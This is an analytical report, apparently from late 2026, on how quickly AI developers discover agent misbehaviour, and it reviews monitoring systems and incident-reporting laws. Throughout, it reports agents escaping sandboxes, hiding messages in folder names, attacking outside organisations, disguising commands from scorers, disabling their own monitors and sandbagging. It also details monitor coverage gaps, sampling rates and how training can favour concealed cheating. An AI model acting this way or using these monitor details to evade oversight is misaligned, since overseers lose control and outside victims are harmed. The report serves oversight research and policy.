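METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't settle the matter. It did find that agents in July were generally inclined to help their peers. Some even volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, to gather information for the group. This fits a learned habit of cooperation, whatever its source, better than each agent's pursuit of its own score, though many of the volunteers had little chance of passing anyway.

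The July repair illustrates why a fault in training outlasts the conditions that produced it. When OpenAI rebuilt the package server, it erased the agents' messages, but the model kept what it had learned. The agents that set up a new board on July 8 ran on a model that had trained while the old board existed. They used a new method, hiding messages in folder names, so closing the old channel had not removed the model's tendency to look for a way to pass messages.

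If OpenAI had acted when an internal team saw the first board around May 26, it could have returned the affected run to a checkpoint from before the first note, losing about two weeks' training. It now plans to use severity thresholds to decide whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run. The last option leaves a fault in training because OpenAI judges it to be mild. In the May and June runs, the severity rose while the rate held steady, so OpenAI would have to keep checking that judgement until the run ended.

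### Faults that training did not strengthen

Anthropic's study of biased reasoning suggests that not every fault grows during training. The mild forms Anthropic counted in RL stayed roughly level or became less common in all five models it checked. In certain computer and website tasks, Mythos 5 excused a reckless or dishonest act as simulated in 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late in training. Opus 5's average score on the separate simulated tests also improved, from about 4.4 early in RL to 1.7 near the end. Anthropic concluded that its environments did not seem to reward biased reasoning consistently, and it found no single root cause.

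Under the formula for the odds of cheating, a behaviour spreads only if it scores better than the alternatives. If it scores the same, Δ is zero and its odds stay constant, and if it scores worse, they fall. In some of the computer tasks, a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable, so the model guessed passwords or invented data. If these attempts usually failed, training would have discouraged them.

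The falling rates don't fully rule out that training contributed to the misbehaviour, however. Anthropic changed its mix of tasks between models, which makes the models hard to compare, and it isn't sure how closely the mild forms relate to what Mythos 5 did when it attacked PyPI. A habit that is harmless in training can also be dangerous elsewhere. The websites in those tasks were simulated, so the model's excuse was correct. Anthropic suspects that a model trained mostly on simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

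In one episode, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket but had no card. It recognised that using a colleague's card without clear permission might be financial misuse, but used it because it was in a sandbox. A reviewer checking the episode for real damage would have found none.

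## Reviewing every run as it happens

The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more training and outside damage a developer has to undo. An obvious remedy is to have models read every run while it is still going, and to stop the harmful ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved in this direction since July 2026. The argument for going all the way has five premises:

1. Models can read every transcript at a price developers can afford.
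2. They will flag most serious misbehaviour.
3. A person or an automatic stop will act on the flag before the run ends.
4. Monitoring will cover every run.
5. The monitors will stay reliable as developers train new models.

If all five hold, the discovery delay can fall from months to minutes.

The proposal can help even if its assumptions don't hold perfectly. Suppose 95% of serious incidents happen in monitored runs, the monitors flag 80% of those, and somebody acts promptly on 90% of the flags. About 68 in every 100 incidents are then discovered within an hour. If the other 32 each take 120 days to discover, the median delay is under an hour but the average is still 38 days. How reassuring this is depends on whether the missed incidents are the milder ones.

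### What the companies have built

After its July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its cyber evaluations that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly getting online. If so, the classifier blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring to most other agent use inside the company. But if the monitor still reads only 0.2% of most tool-using traffic outside common coding set-ups, Anthropic is far from reviewing every run.

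OpenAI described its own system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on October 29, 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains the system's layers. The layer that needs the least compute uses activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity instead of its text. Next, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent goes back through the available transcripts, checks what the evaluation was for, and can write code to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment, so an alert that one classifies as ordinary hacking practice may still concern the other. A fourth layer carries out further automated investigation.

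OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as much as possible, which produces more false alarms, and it sends the reviewer a random 5% of what the probes clear. A single incident that the probes miss therefore has a one-in-20 chance of reaching the reviewer. If they miss the same fault in 20 runs, the chance that at least one of those runs reaches the reviewer is 64%. Reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models, and internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, go straight to the reviewer.

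### How fast the response is

OpenAI has published several response times, but they are different kinds of evidence. Some are targets and only two come from a real incident.

| Step | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between checks on frontier RL and Codex | 30 minutes | Planned |
| From a monitor's finding to a notice to staff | 30 minutes | Target |
| For staff to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity | 30 minutes | Rule for the most severe alerts |
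| From the agents' escape to an alert, in a replay of the Hugging Face attack | About 30 minutes | Simulation |
| From an agent's reaching the internet in September to a flag | Under 15 minutes | Real incident |
| From that flag to a person's starting to review it | 3 minutes | Real incident |

In the replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The break-in began on July 11, so the alert was probably triggered by the escape on the night of July 9, when an agent that had taken control of its sandbox's host machine got online. But other agents had been reaching the internet since just after midnight on July 8, so the alert would have come nearly two days after the first forbidden connection. Responders could still have prevented the attack if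 they had acted on the alert, but OpenAI had already improved its monitors using what it knew about this incident.

The September case is better evidence because nobody had prepared the monitor for it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that the team could investigate while the training run was still going. In May, by contrast, an internal team had seen agents getting online without permission about 55 days before OpenAI understood what its agents were doing. This is a large improvement, but it is only one case. When OpenAI looked for other agents that had used the same route, it found some that its monitors had flagged but rated too low.

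OpenAI's reviewer currently checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. An agent can take hundreds of actions in one turn, which is presumably why the company wants a check at least every 30 minutes. In the Mythos 5 run, the first summary came at about action 870, after the model had reached the internet at action 30 but before it published the malicious package at around action 1,400. Even OpenAI's current schedule would have given a monitor one chance to prevent the upload, if the monitor had recognised the problem.

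The planned intervals are too long for a harmful act that comes without earlier signs. Waiting 30 minutes for a check, 30 for the notice and 30 for a decision takes an hour and a half in total. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but fifteen machines had already installed it. Without earlier signs, only a check before each command, like Anthropic's classifier, could have stopped such an upload.

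### Stopping a run automatically

Someone still has to act on an alert. On July 19, OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. When the new monitors raise their most severe alerts, staff are paged at any hour and can end the experiment. OpenAI said in August that it was also working on a way to end evaluations if nobody answered the page promptly.

Automatic stops are faster but interrupt legitimate work. A 20-hour run checked every 30 minutes has 40 checks. If the monitor wrongly stops harmless work once in 1,000 checks, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 4% of harmless runs. At one error in 100 checks, it will interrupt a third of them. Automatic stops are therefore much more practical for a few clear signs, such as an unexpected internet connection, than for a general suspicion of dishonesty. A developer can also reduce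 the disruption by pausing a run and saving its state, so that the work can continue after a false alarm.

Stopping runs can also distort capability tests, which measure how far a model can get. A monitor is most likely to end the attempts in which the model tries hardest, and a developer that counts those as failures will underestimate the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, acknowledges a related problem, that safeguards that block actions limit what researchers can learn about how a model would behave without them.

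On October 3 and 6, OpenAI agents doing routine internal coding work weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. Neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI also found several cases in which agents had launched unmonitored workloads.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* adds that OpenAI gave neither incident its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately. That may have been reasonable if the rating measures damage, since neither agent was attacking anything. But weakened monitoring makes every later act harder to discover, so a scale based on visible damage will rate it too low, as it would have rated the message board in May. The incidents show a gap in stopping runs, but neither The Korea Times nor Help Net Security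 reports when anyone at OpenAI noticed, so we can't tell how long discovery took.

METR's catalogue of earlier incidents contained no agent that had taken effective steps to disable a monitor. The October cases make that record less reassuring. OpenAI says "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation" and doesn't know whether its agents were following instructions too zealously or have some tendency to evade monitoring. The motive matters less to the discovery delay than the result, because an agent that can weaken a monitor by mistake could also do it on purpose. OpenAI has since told its coding agents' automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring.

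### Covering every run

In August, OpenAI aimed to monitor chains of thought wherever a model had tools. The Tribune reported that by the end of October, the system covered all internal Codex traffic and every RL run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September. It also covered most workloads for the weaker models above GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, reports that monitoring covers all internal deployments of frontier models that use tools, and most other settings inside and outside the company. Based on the company's own statements, OpenAI has carried out much of the plan in about three months, though how much remains unmonitored is unknown.

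*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a newsletter's account of an earlier OpenAI system for coding agents, put the unmonitored share of agent activity below 0.1%, mainly in custom or local deployments. That figure can mislead because it left out evaluations, where the Hugging Face attack began, and because the unmonitored activity was not a random sample. People who set up their own deployments probably do unusual work, and permissions and network settings are most likely to be wrong in unusual set-ups.

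News reports differ on what went unmonitored in October. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* says OpenAI was not monitoring the models involved because they were less capable. Help Net Security says the agents were still monitored, but the workloads they had launched were not. Help Net Security's version is more plausible, because one of the agents ran on Astra itself. TechRadar may have had in mind a separate exemption it mentions, under which OpenAI had not required monitoring for models on the level of GPT-6 Luna.

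When agents can start their own workloads, a developer can't ensure that every run is monitored by asking employees to list their projects. But every run, whoever starts it, has to request output from the developer's model servers. Refusing requests there from any workload without a working monitor would prevent most unmonitored runs. Anthropic is building controls on these servers to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The same controls could apply to runs that agents start.

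### When the monitor affects the reward

Monitoring is hardest during training, because training changes the model being monitored. If a monitor's verdict lowers the reward, the model may learn to avoid detection while continuing to misbehave. This concern became prominent with OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which showed that a language model could detect cheating by reading another model's chain of thought. When the researchers penalised the monitored model for its "bad thoughts", it learned to hide its intent, and most of the misbehaviour continued.

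A simple calculation shows when a penalty will backfire. Suppose honest attempts at a task score *h* on average, undetected cheating scores 1, and cheating that the monitor flags scores 0. If the monitor's recall for one form of cheating is *d*, that form scores 1 − d on average. It beats honesty whenever

d < 1 − h

If honest attempts average 0.4, the monitor has to catch more than 60% of cheating for honesty to score higher on average. A monitor that catches 95% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating reduces the average score for open cheating to 0.05 but leaves concealed cheating at 0.7, so training will favour concealment. On a broken task that nobody can solve honestly, honest attempts score zero, so cheating still scores higher on average unless the monitor catches all of it.

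A heavier penalty lowers the recall the monitor needs, but it also punishes honest attempts that the monitor flags by mistake. A model in training tries many variations, so the monitor's recall matters most for the form of cheating it catches least often. Good average recall gives little protection if training can find that form.

Automatic stops create the same incentive, because the model loses its reward when an episode ends early. Anthropic modified its live classifier before using it in RL to avoid encouraging the model to evade it. The company hasn't explained the modification. One possible method is to discard the episodes that the monitor flags, so that they neither strengthen nor weaken any behaviour. This removes the direct penalty for being open about cheating, but cheating that the monitor misses is still rewarded and can become more common.

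Both companies try to keep chains of thought out of the reward, though Anthropic has accidentally trained on some. But OpenAI is adding reward models that identify and discourage misaligned behaviour during training. Even if these reward models judge only actions, the inequality still applies, and the model being trained could learn to cheat in ways that look innocent in its command history.

Developers can also select for cheating that the monitor misses when they act on its flags. OpenAI says that flags during RL help it decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model. The first cheats in 2% of episodes and the monitor catches 90% of those, so it flags 1.8% of all episodes. The second cheats in 3% and the monitor catches 40% of those, so it flags 1.2%. A developer that prefers the version with fewer flags will choose the one that cheats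 more. This selection is much weaker than training, because people make few such choices, but withholding the chain of thought from the grader doesn't prevent it.

### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

Researchers call a model monitorable if a reader can reliably detect its misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that reading chains of thought works better in practical settings than watching actions alone, and that most leading models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable. It also warned that this monitorability may not last if training methods or data change, or even if models keep getting larger.

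OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and takes this to mean that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

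These results come mostly from tests in which people asked for evasion, so they don't show that Astra hides things unprompted. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as Sol did. A less monitorable model would also receive fewer flags, so the count alone can't show how much of the drop reflects better behaviour. At least some of it probably does, because Astra also did better on OpenAI's separate alignment evaluations.

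Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that monitorability "has no good substitute now", according to Transformer, a news site about AI. Activation probes and network logs may become more important because they don't depend on what a model writes. But probes are so sensitive that they produce many false alarms, and network logs can't show that a model lied to a user.

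In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi makes a broader objection that a developer that keeps patching whatever problem it catches next is sitting on a time bomb, because the problems that remain will be those it can't catch. This is a convincing warning against relying on monitoring alone, but less so against monitoring itself, since OpenAI describes alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Without monitoring, a developer would still have the problems it can't catch, as well as many that monitoring would have caught.

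### What full review costs

Developers can have a model read each finished transcript once, but live review needs repeated checks. OpenAI limits the compute this takes by showing its reviewer only the recent part of a run, so the reviewer may never flag a plan made up of innocent-looking steps. The investigator goes back through the rest of the run only after a flag. OpenAI says that monitoring all public use of Astra that involves tools has a "significant compute cost". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by thezvi that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. OpenAI has not said how much compute the monitoring uses or how much it shifted.

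Checking before each command also takes time. If every check took two seconds, a run as long as Mythos 5's would take about an hour longer. That delay is tolerable in a run of ten hours or more, but it would irritate an employee waiting for an answer.

Staff have to be available at all hours. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works around 1,800 of them, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people. OpenAI's alerts go to both security and research staff, so keeping someone from each group on duty would take about ten. Having people on call from home is cheaper, but someone woken at night may need most of the 30 minutes to work out what the experiment was for.

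Pausing the whole programme costs far more. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days. Assuming a cost of $1 million a day for each run, that is $11 million per run. Competitors also keep working during a pause. Catching a fault early can save that much in discarded training, but managers see the cost of a pause immediately and can only estimate what it prevented.

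### Safety cases for monitoring

OpenAI resumed training on October 1. Three days earlier, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The proposal is based on the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI calls full safety cases for AI an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

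After the October incidents, the company said it would require a safety case specifically for monitoring from every category of workload, and would automatically terminate workloads without a valid one. Someone would then have to show that an evaluation's monitoring worked before it could run, whereas in July an evaluation could run unmonitored simply because no one had arranged monitoring.

A useful case would have to establish all five premises for the workload in question, and showing good recall takes many tests. To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor catches more than 95% of a given kind of attack, a developer would have to plant 59 such attacks and see the monitor catch every one. To claim more than 99% with the same confidence, it would need 299. The developer would also have to repeat the tests during training, because the model may become harder to monitor.

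A safety case can also be wrong about the facts. Before July, both companies could have argued persuasively that their cyber evaluations were safe because the sandboxes had no internet access. A safety case therefore needs results from attempts to break the safeguards, as well as a description of them. OpenAI says it now has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape its sandboxes and reach the internet, which would supply some of that evidence.

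The developer also judges the case it has written. OpenAI says that its internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee those decisions. These reviewers can send a weak case back, but they belong to the organisation that loses out from each day's delay.

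## Reporting duties and outside investigators

A developer's reviewers work for the company whose safeguards they judge. Governments can add outside pressure by requiring developers to report incidents, and victims or independent researchers may find incidents the developer missed.

A duty to report incidents doesn't require a developer to look for them. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident limits the disclosure delay but not the discovery delay. Similarly, requiring landlords to report gas leaks within a day, without requiring them to test the pipes, speeds up reports of known leaks but doesn't help find leaks that nobody has noticed.

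### Whether reporting rules discourage searching

A reporting duty could even lengthen the discovery delay, because a developer that finds an incident can no longer fix it quietly. Suppose a search costs *C* and has a probability *p* of finding an incident, which the developer must then report at a cost of *R* in legal fees, lost customers and embarrassment. If the developer doesn't search, outsiders expose the incident with probability *q*, at a higher cost *L*. A developer that considers only these costs will search if

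C + pR < pqL

Suppose a search costs $11,000, the earlier estimate for Anthropic's July search, and has a 10% chance of finding misbehaviour. If reporting the misbehaviour costs $5 million and exposure by outsiders costs $20 million, the developer will search only if the chance of exposure is above about 26%. The price of the search hardly affects that threshold.

Audits and whistleblowers give a developer more reason to search for misbehaviour because they make exposure more likely. Penalties and damage to the company's reputation make exposure more expensive. If exposure cost $40 million, the developer would search whenever the chance of exposure was above 13%. The developer also has its own reason to look for faults in training, since they waste more computing time the longer they last. It has much less incentive to look for a break-in by its model at another organisation, which may cost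 the developer nothing until the victim complains.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic searched its evaluation logs in July although no reporting deadline required it to, and it published what it found within a week. But if Reuters' sources are right, people inside OpenAI resisted a wider investigation of the wiki edits.

### Deadlines in California, New York and the EU

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

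Few of the incidents in 2026 would qualify. The definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only one category requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

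Anthropic's four break-ins probably fall outside these categories, since the company reports no injuries or attempts to conceal evidence. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands by running a different command from the one the record showed. The disguises were aimed at the evaluation's scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether a scorer counts as monitoring.

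New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its reporting rule, New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so. This wording makes it harder for a developer to argue, as one might in California, that it hadn't discovered an incident until its investigation ended. A transcript that nobody has opened doesn't start the 72 hours, and because the section doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, a company could still dispute whether an observation by one team does.

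The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, added deadlines that run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The duty to keep track of incidents comes closer to requiring developers to look for them than the American reporting deadlines do, but it doesn't specify how many training and evaluation transcripts a developer must read. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when many of the incidents of 2026 happened.

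| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline | Keeping logs | Reviewing logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No general duty | No general duty |
| New York, RAISE Act reporting section | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No duty | No duty |
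| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | Incident documentation, for five years | No fixed amount |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | – | None | Recommended | Monitoring recommended |

### Indirect duties to look

If a developer redacts a safety document that it has to publish, California requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) contains the same requirement for New York, but neither provision covers transcripts.

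California's law could still require developers to look for misbehaviour if they have promised to do so. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies critical safety incidents. If it commits in the framework to monitoring every training run, it breaks the law by leaving some unmonitored. This gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less. The law also forbids a developer from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that claims to have its models under control without having checked may struggle to use that defence.

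The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI's review of its old logs reportedly costs in two days. The publicity would probably matter more than the fine to a company of that size.

SB 53 may do more about warnings that staff notice but leaders never hear about. Large developers must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers. They must also give an employee who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. This might not have helped with OpenAI's message board in May, because the team that saw it may not have worked on those risks or may not have thought the message board was dangerous.

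Both states keep incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Confidentiality makes reporting less damaging for a developer, which should weaken the incentive not to search. But it also means other developers may not hear of an incident in time to check their own logs. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic's July search, and a confidential report to a state office would not have done so.

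The states' standard reports will also make discovery delays hard to study. They must include the date of the incident but need not include the date the developer discovered it. A regulator could therefore calculate the total delay but not how much of it came before discovery. New York could correct this, since Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the state's office consider additional reporting requirements, including information from after an incident.

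### The federal government's voluntary practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on October 16, 2026, sets out ten practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. The US standards institute NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

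The agencies define a control incident much more broadly than California defines a critical safety incident. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". It need not affect anyone outside the company. Exploiting a misconfiguration that people introduced can count, so Anthropic's break-ins would probably qualify even though people caused the network fault. The agencies also define near-misses, which would give developers a reason to record failed escape attempts.

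The agencies don't count actions caused by hostile instructions hidden in a web page as control incidents, because they treat those actions as instructed. This distinction makes sense for judging whether the model was at fault, but it is less useful at the start of an investigation, when investigators may not yet know where the instructions came from.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that let investigators reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning. They should also monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, and keep agents away from the monitors and logs. METR's finding about disguised commands shows why a single record of an agent's actions may not be enough.

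After an incident, developers should check whether similar agents were involved or similar controls failed elsewhere, but this search begins only once they know about a first incident. They should also have people verify the key facts and models from a different family cross-check them. A different model might still be misled by an agent's account, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when METR used it to read transcripts, but it would be less likely to make exactly the same mistakes.

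The agencies recommend notifying every organisation whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not the final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their security staff. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", which leaves them considerable freedom to decide what is feasible.

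A National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If courts adopt that benchmark, a developer that never checked its logs could be liable for an incident it didn't know about, which would give developers a reason to check. The article also advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations, where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the findings. This is ordinary legal advice, but it could keep victims and researchers from seeing the evidence.

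*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) describes a December 3 memo in which the Justice Department asks federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records give a reliable account of what its AI did. The memo singles out zero data retention, under which a model provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. It creates no new legal obligation, and a company with complete logs could have reliable records even if nobody had read them.

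NIST is studying how logging and monitoring should change for AI and may update its log-management guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### The Medicare breach under these rules

In the Medicare case, the agent got into the portal on June 18, 2026. OpenAI recognised the intrusion on August 11 and emailed the Australian government on September 10. The discovery delay was therefore 54 days and the disclosure delay 30 days, which matches the total of 84 days in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

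The table shows how much earlier a report would have arrived under each deadline, assuming the rule applied and the reporting period began on August 11.

| Deadline | Latest date for the report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's actual email | September 10 | 84 |
| California's 15 days | August 26 | 69 |
| The EU code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 16 | 59 |
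| New York's 72 hours | August 14 | 57 |
| The day of discovery | August 11 | 54 |

Even an immediate report would have reached Australia nearly eight weeks after the breach. If OpenAI had been required to review the agent's outside connections within 14 days, it could have discovered the problem by July 2. California's 15-day limit would then have required a report by July 17, only 29 days after the breach. But the review might have missed the problem, as OpenAI took seven weeks longer to recognise an intrusion into a New South Wales government website from the same month.

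These deadlines would probably not have applied. Reading non-public statistics caused no death or injury, so it doesn't meet California's definition unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed catastrophic risk. New York's law had not taken effect. The EU code probably would not cover an internal agent's breach of an Australian system. The federal practices fit best, since nobody had told the agent, which was researching medical spending, to open non-public files. However, they are voluntary and appeared five weeks after OpenAI's email.

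### Victims as a second line of detection

An organisation that an agent attacks has its own logs, which don't depend on what the agent reports or on the developer's monitors. Hugging Face used its own evidence to find and announce its breach before OpenAI knew who was responsible. But the two organisations that Anthropic could reach about its July incidents had not noticed them.

A developer learns of an intrusion from the victim only if the victim notices it, traces it to the developer and reaches someone there who will act. Suppose victims notice 30% of intrusions, trace a third of those to the developer and reach the right person half the time. The developer then has a 5% chance of hearing about any one intrusion this way. If agents attack 20 organisations, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the developer hears from at least one victim is 64%. Victims are therefore more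 likely to expose a widespread problem than a single break-in.

Developers can improve the last of those steps at little cost. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel for reports from affected outsiders, and California requires developers releasing a new model to publish a way for people to contact them. California and New York also let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. These channels don't help victims who don't know that an AI agent was involved.

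The TechRadar opinion piece, by an executive at the security vendor Mitiga, argues that the federal practices neglect victims. The executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and believes the real number is over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The federal document tells developers to notify victims, but its intended readers are mainly organisations that train or test agents. A hospital or government office would find little in it about what records to keep.

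Victims often delete their logs after a fixed period, so a late notice may arrive when they can no longer check it. In a breach like Medicare's, an organisation that kept logs for 60 days would have lost the evidence before OpenAI's email arrived, while one that kept them for 90 days would have had six days left to save it. The Mitiga executive recommends keeping audit logs for longer and cites two other delays. A fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police on July 18 went undetected for 72 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Mitiga may benefit if companies spend more on logging, but these delays support the advice.

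### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

Independent investigators can check a developer's account of an incident, but so far they have usually arrived after the incident was discovered. METR's team first went to OpenAI's offices on July 29, nine days after OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit for METR, but the visits eventually totalled six days. OpenAI invited METR back on August 5 and 6, after METR raised questions about how the data had been assembled, and again on August 15 and 16, when OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts. METR had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, referred to a stage of their project. It learned only on the last visit that PHASEONE was an agent's name, so the two days originally planned would not have been enough to correct this basic misunderstanding.

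OpenAI also set the investigation's scope, which ran from June 26 to July 13 and excluded the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not vouch for it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

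METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. A greater difficulty was that METR relies on developers to keep inviting it. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its work "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" and that this concern affected its decisions during drafting and redaction. The admission is good evidence that the worry about reporting rules also applies to voluntary investigations, because a developer that expects a damaging report can decline to invite anyone.

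Anthropic has agreed to broader terms. METR has an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can agree to extend, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The central evidence is seven runs, compared with about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI, so METR should be able to read more of it directly and rely less on the AI agents it found unreliable there.

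Anthropic's terms also give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This access matters more for late discovery than the extra weeks do, because investigators who can look beyond the known cases may find others. Anthropic's staff had already found the January break-in just by gathering files for METR. At OpenAI, METR could not examine what happened in May, when an internal team saw the message board, because it fell outside the agreed dates.

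Outsiders would reliably shorten the discovery delay only if they had access before anyone knew of an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers have independent auditors assess their monitoring and incident detection. Such an audit could reveal that a set of evaluations is unmonitored before a model misbehaves in one of them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to let an auditor search their logs.
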